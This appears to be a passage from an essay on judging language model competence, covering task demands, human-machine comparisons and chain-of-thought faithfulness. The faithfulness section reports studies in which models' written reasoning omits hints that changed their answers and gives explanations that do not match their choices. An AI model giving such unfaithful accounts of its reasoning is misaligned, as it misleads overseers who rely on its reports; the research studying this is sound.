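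That suggestion works better for grammar than for common sense. A model's probabilities can differ between tile and carpet by too little to change its answer about the glass, and calling that competence would overstate the model's ability. Researchers also can't always get the probabilities. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped providing the probabilities they needed from one of its models.

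Child psychologists use the term *task demands* for obstacles in a test that have nothing to do with the ability it should measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether these demands hurt weaker models more, as they do younger children. In one of their puzzles, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. The model had to write out the answer in the more demanding version, but only had to give $1.50 a higher probability than $3 in the less demanding one.

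Thirteen open models with 1 to 70 billion weights generally scored higher with the less demanding methods. This advantage was smaller in larger models for number patterns, word prediction and grammar. For puzzles like the coat, the effect of model size was not statistically significant. Hu and Frank also tested one model on number patterns and word prediction at ten points during its training. The less demanding methods revealed its abilities earlier.

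A test that makes fewer demands beyond the skill it measures isn't necessarily easier. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but the added difficulty is still arithmetic, whereas turning the sums into stories about shopping adds a demand that isn't.

Some of the hidden ability is doubtful, however. On puzzles like the coat, the small models slightly favored the right answer over the tempting one, but they favored other, odd answers much more strongly. A person who thinks the coat costs $7 hasn't solved the puzzle, even if she would pick $1.50 over $3. Choosing an answer also isn't always easier than writing one, as GPT-4's trouble with picking the right summary showed. Hu and Frank attribute such cases to answer options that researchers designed to be confusing.

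The models in these experiments are now several generations old, but the problem still comes up. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 false-belief study by Kouwenhoven and colleagues. A model with only pretraining may be unable to reply in the required format, yet show the relevant ability in the probabilities it assigns to different story endings. The format matters less for models trained to answer questions, but they can still run out of space for their reasoning.

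### Fair comparisons between people and machines

Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should allow for the different limits on people and machines. An adult who says "swimmed" by mistake still knows the past tense of "swim". Infants drop their favorite toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in midair than at one in which it rests on a surface. Psychologists infer that infants expect unsupported objects to fall, and that they drop toys because they can't yet control their hands well.

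Sometimes a fair comparison requires putting people under the same constraints as the machine. Image-recognition networks confidently labeled certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo", which no person would do unprompted. But such a network has to choose from a fixed list of labels and can't answer "gray bars on a swirly background". When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from labels on the same list, the people agreed with the network more often than chance.

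Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply this reasoning to language models in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. They observe that researchers readily point out when a model succeeds without competence, but seldom ask whether a model that fails might still be competent. They call this bias *auxiliary oversight*, the assumption that failure always means the model lacks the ability.

One of their examples concerns sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. Lakretz and colleagues found in 2022 that people matched subjects with verbs in such sentences better than models did. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had to answer without preparation. When Lampinen added a few worked examples to the models' prompts in 2023, the models did as well as people or better.

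Another of their examples concerns time to compute. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model in 2025 that can repeat part of its internal computation before it answers. They gave it a sentence about someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, but has to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions, the model favored "jars" as the thing that was too big. After more, it correctly favored "glow sticks". Like reasoning models, models of this kind can use extra time, so Katzir's argument no longer holds in general.

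The other bias is *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a model lacks an ability if it doesn't do the task as people do. An example is denying that Claude can add just because it combines a rough estimate with the last digit. Millière and Rathkopf judge competence by how general and flexible the method is. They would count an unfamiliar general method as competence, as Block did for his Martians, but not a huge table of memorized sums.

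### When hidden competence becomes an excuse

A defender of the model can blame almost any failure on some obstacle. If the defender can choose the obstacle after seeing the result, almost no failure will count against the model.

Firestone's account avoids this because he also describes failures that remained after researchers removed the obvious obstacles. Chimpanzees raised around people don't learn to speak, but this might be because their vocal tracts can't produce the sounds. So researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky while he lived with a human family. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Firestone takes this as much stronger evidence that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

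Firestone gives a similar example for machines. In 2018, Kim, Ricci and Serre trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all of them did little or no better than chance. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, but the best network was still at chance after a million. There were only two possible labels and the shapes were easy to see, so it is hard to attribute the failure to a performance limit. The result applies only to those networks, but it shows that the distinction between competence and performance can count against a system as well as for it.

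Millière and Rathkopf's account of grammar tests suggests two conditions for blaming a low score on a task demand. The demand must lower the score, and it must be separate from the ability being tested. Questions about grammar meet the second condition, because forming sentences is a different skill from discussing them. That condition is much harder to meet when GPT-4o says that Mary doesn't know about the mold but predicts that she will report it. Predicting what people will do from their beliefs is a large part of understanding beliefs, so a defender can't treat it as a separate demand that the model fails despite understanding beliefs.

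In other cases, researchers disagree about which abilities are separate from the one being tested. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse on letter-sequence puzzles when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without tools. Giving models a program that only counts would test this explanation. If their scores recover, counting was probably the obstacle, and if not, Lewis and Mitchell's conclusion becomes more plausible.

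A claim that a model has hidden competence is testable if the claim's defender names the obstacle in advance and predicts how the model will perform without it. Suppose someone claims that a model understands why a dropped glass is less likely to break on carpet, but fails a test because the questions are too long. The model should then do better on shorter questions, provided the shorter wording doesn't contain a hint. It should also do badly on long questions about subjects it is known to understand. A model that doesn't understand how the landing surface matters should gain much less from shorter questions. Each time these predictions fail and the defender names another obstacle, the claim deserves less credence.

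According to Millière and Rathkopf, looking inside a model is the most direct way to check for hidden competence. The network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock had begun to build a general method while it still relied on memorized answers, and researchers could observe this competence rather than assume it.

Researchers should judge people and models by the same standard. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks why researchers would discount people's errors as slips but count a model's errors against it. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Cameron Buckner describes one version of this bias, which he calls "anthropofabulation", as scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Anyone who blames an ambiguous question when people answer that the stew on the table gets warmer should do the same when a model gives that answer.

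### True of the world or true of the model

So far, a good explanation has meant one that is correct about its subject. A correct explanation may still not be faithful, meaning that it may not accurately describe the model's reasoning. An explanation can also be faithful but incorrect. For example, a student might draw a curved path for a ball leaving a spiral tube and explain that the ball was already curving. She is wrong about the ball but may be right about her own reasoning. An examiner with a physics textbook can grade only what her explanation implies about the ball.

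People's reports about themselves aren't reliably faithful either. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In their stockings study, a pair's position influenced whether shoppers chose it, but none gave position as a reason, and almost all denied its influence when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their behavior using general ideas about what causes such behavior. If so, their explanations will be right when the real cause is obvious and wrong when it isn't, and a well-informed stranger's explanations should be about as accurate.

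This conclusion has been cited more than it has been tested. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes "Telling More Than We Can Know" as perhaps the most cited article in the recent history of consciousness studies, but notes that no experimental research program was continuing its work. The timing of an explanation may also matter. People who describe their thinking after finishing a task forget or invent a good deal, which is less of a problem when they think aloud during the task.

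The steps a reasoning model writes may omit something that influenced its answer. Researchers test for this by asking a multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time, such as a remark that a professor favors option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that such studies had each covered at most four models, and sets out to test open reasoning models from many more developers. It also describes experiments that cut a model's written reasoning short or added mistakes to it. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the missing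 or altered steps. How much the answers depended on the written reasoning varied considerably from task to task.

Explanations can be unfaithful even when the prompt contains no hint. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) cites a 2019 demonstration that an inconsequential change to the prompt could lead a model to generate two contradictory explanations.

A model that doesn't mention the hint in its explanation might still understand the subject. A student who copies an answer from her neighbor can write a sound justification for it if she knows the material. Hint tests show that a model's stated reason often isn't why it gave its answer, but they don't show that the model lacks the knowledge in that reason. They also become less informative as models improve, because newer models are harder to sway with a hint. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 report on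 Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated tests of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

### Whether explanations help others predict

Researchers can also test faithfulness without misleading the model. If an explanation names what decided an answer, it should help someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models this way, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

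The questions come from seven existing datasets. In one, the model receives a description of a patient and answers whether the patient has heart disease. Five other models then predict its answer for a patient whose description differs in at most two respects, such as age and cholesterol. They predict once given only the original answer, and once given the explanation as well.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations provide:

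NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

NSG stands for *normalized simulatability gain*. If the predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. A perfect score is 100%, and a negative score means the explanations made predictions worse.

Explanations helped every model, with scores from 11% to 36.5%. In absolute terms, they raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points. Larger models did better within the Qwen family, but there was no clear trend among the commercial models. Olmo 3's explanations seemed to become more faithful during post-training.

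Some explanations led predictors to the wrong answer. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it does this to all five predictors, which happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and 6% to 9% for the leading commercial ones. In one example, a self-driving car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle that the car should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Both choices kill the men, so the stated principle can't explain both answers. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

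Models also vary their answers at random, and no explanation could predict this variation. To estimate its effect, the researchers asked two models the same questions many times. A perfect predictor would have scored 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, but the actual scores were about 35%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a well-informed outside model could explain an answer as well as the model that gave it, a possibility Nisbett and Wilson raised about people. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored only 1.7 to 4.3 points higher. For the GPT-5 family, the score was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with another family's. Across all five families, borrowed explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit of the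 models' own. Apparently, any capable model that sees the question and the answer can supply most of what makes these explanations useful.

Mayne and colleagues take the small remaining advantage as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, but it could also have a simpler source. A model that treats age as very important in heart disease will probably give it a lot of weight in diagnoses and mention it when explaining them. Its explanation will then fit its later answers better than another model's would, even if it has no access to how it reached the first answer. This is less than self-knowledge, but it is close to what the theory view predicts, since the same belief about age affects both the answers and the explanations.

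An explanation can predict a model's other answers without expressing a theory. A model that answers "it breaks, because things that fall on tile break" may be describing its recipe exactly. An observer could then predict all its answers about tile, including the wrong answer that a glass breaks after falling one centimeter. Successful prediction is therefore evidence that the explanation is true of the model, but little evidence of how good the model's knowledge is. The test also relies on the model treating similar questions the same way. If models switch between mechanisms, as Beckmann and Queloz suggest, an explanation could be faithful to one answer and still give a wrong prediction for the next.

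People seem to benefit less from explanations than models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions after showing them its answer to a related question. The volunteers were right 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them. The difference is about 15 correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of this rise may be due to the procedure, because the volunteers saw explanations only in the second phase.

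The volunteers' comments suggest why explanations can mislead. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied to the next question. In other cases, a convincing detail distracted volunteers from what would decide the answer. For example, an explanation about mail carriers mentioned more dangerous jobs, and one volunteer concluded from this that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth call such explanations persuasive but not diagnostic. GPT-4 is an old model and the study had only 28 participants, but the gap between confidence and accuracy is a good reason not to judge an explanation by how much it seems to clarify.

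### A better test

A better test would score, on each item, both how well a model explains a principle and how well it applies it. Take the principle that a fall does less damage when the landing takes longer. After asking why a glass survives a fall onto carpet, the researchers could ask what happens to a phone that falls onto a thick folded towel. They could then repeat the question with a towel that has been soaked and frozen overnight, and with one that is blue instead of white. A model should predict more damage with the frozen towel and no change with the blue one. A model following the recipe that towels are soft would get the frozen version wrong.

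With perhaps 100 principles, the results would fill the four cells of the earlier table and show whether the model's explanations predict what it can do. The researchers should keep the new cases private until they have tested every model. They should also ask each question more than once, so that they don't mistake a lucky guess for an ability or a slip for the lack of one.

People should answer the same questions as the model, with the same instructions and examples. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, argue that claims about how machines compare with people require rigorous testing of the people too. The human comparison matters here because passing all three towel cases is a strict standard. Someone who gets each case right 95% of the time, with independent errors, will pass all three for only about 86% of the principles.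 A model that reaches 86% should not count as deficient if people do no better.

The test should also accept answers in several formats, such as a written prediction, a choice between two outcomes and, for open models, the probabilities of each outcome. Researchers would have to report the results for every format, not just the best one. A model that guesses between two options in each of three formats has an 87.5% chance of being right in at least one, so picking the best format would make guessing look like hidden competence. If a task demand is really hiding competence, the same format should cause trouble across many unrelated subjects.

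Finally, other people or models could use the explanation to predict the model's answers about the towels. An observer who reads that carpets lengthen the stopping time should expect the model to say that the frozen towel is worse for the phone. If the model says that freezing the towel makes no difference, its explanation was a poor guide to its other answers, even though it was true of carpets. A model that explained the carpet badly but was right about frozen towels, helmets and bent knees would still deserve credit for understanding impacts.
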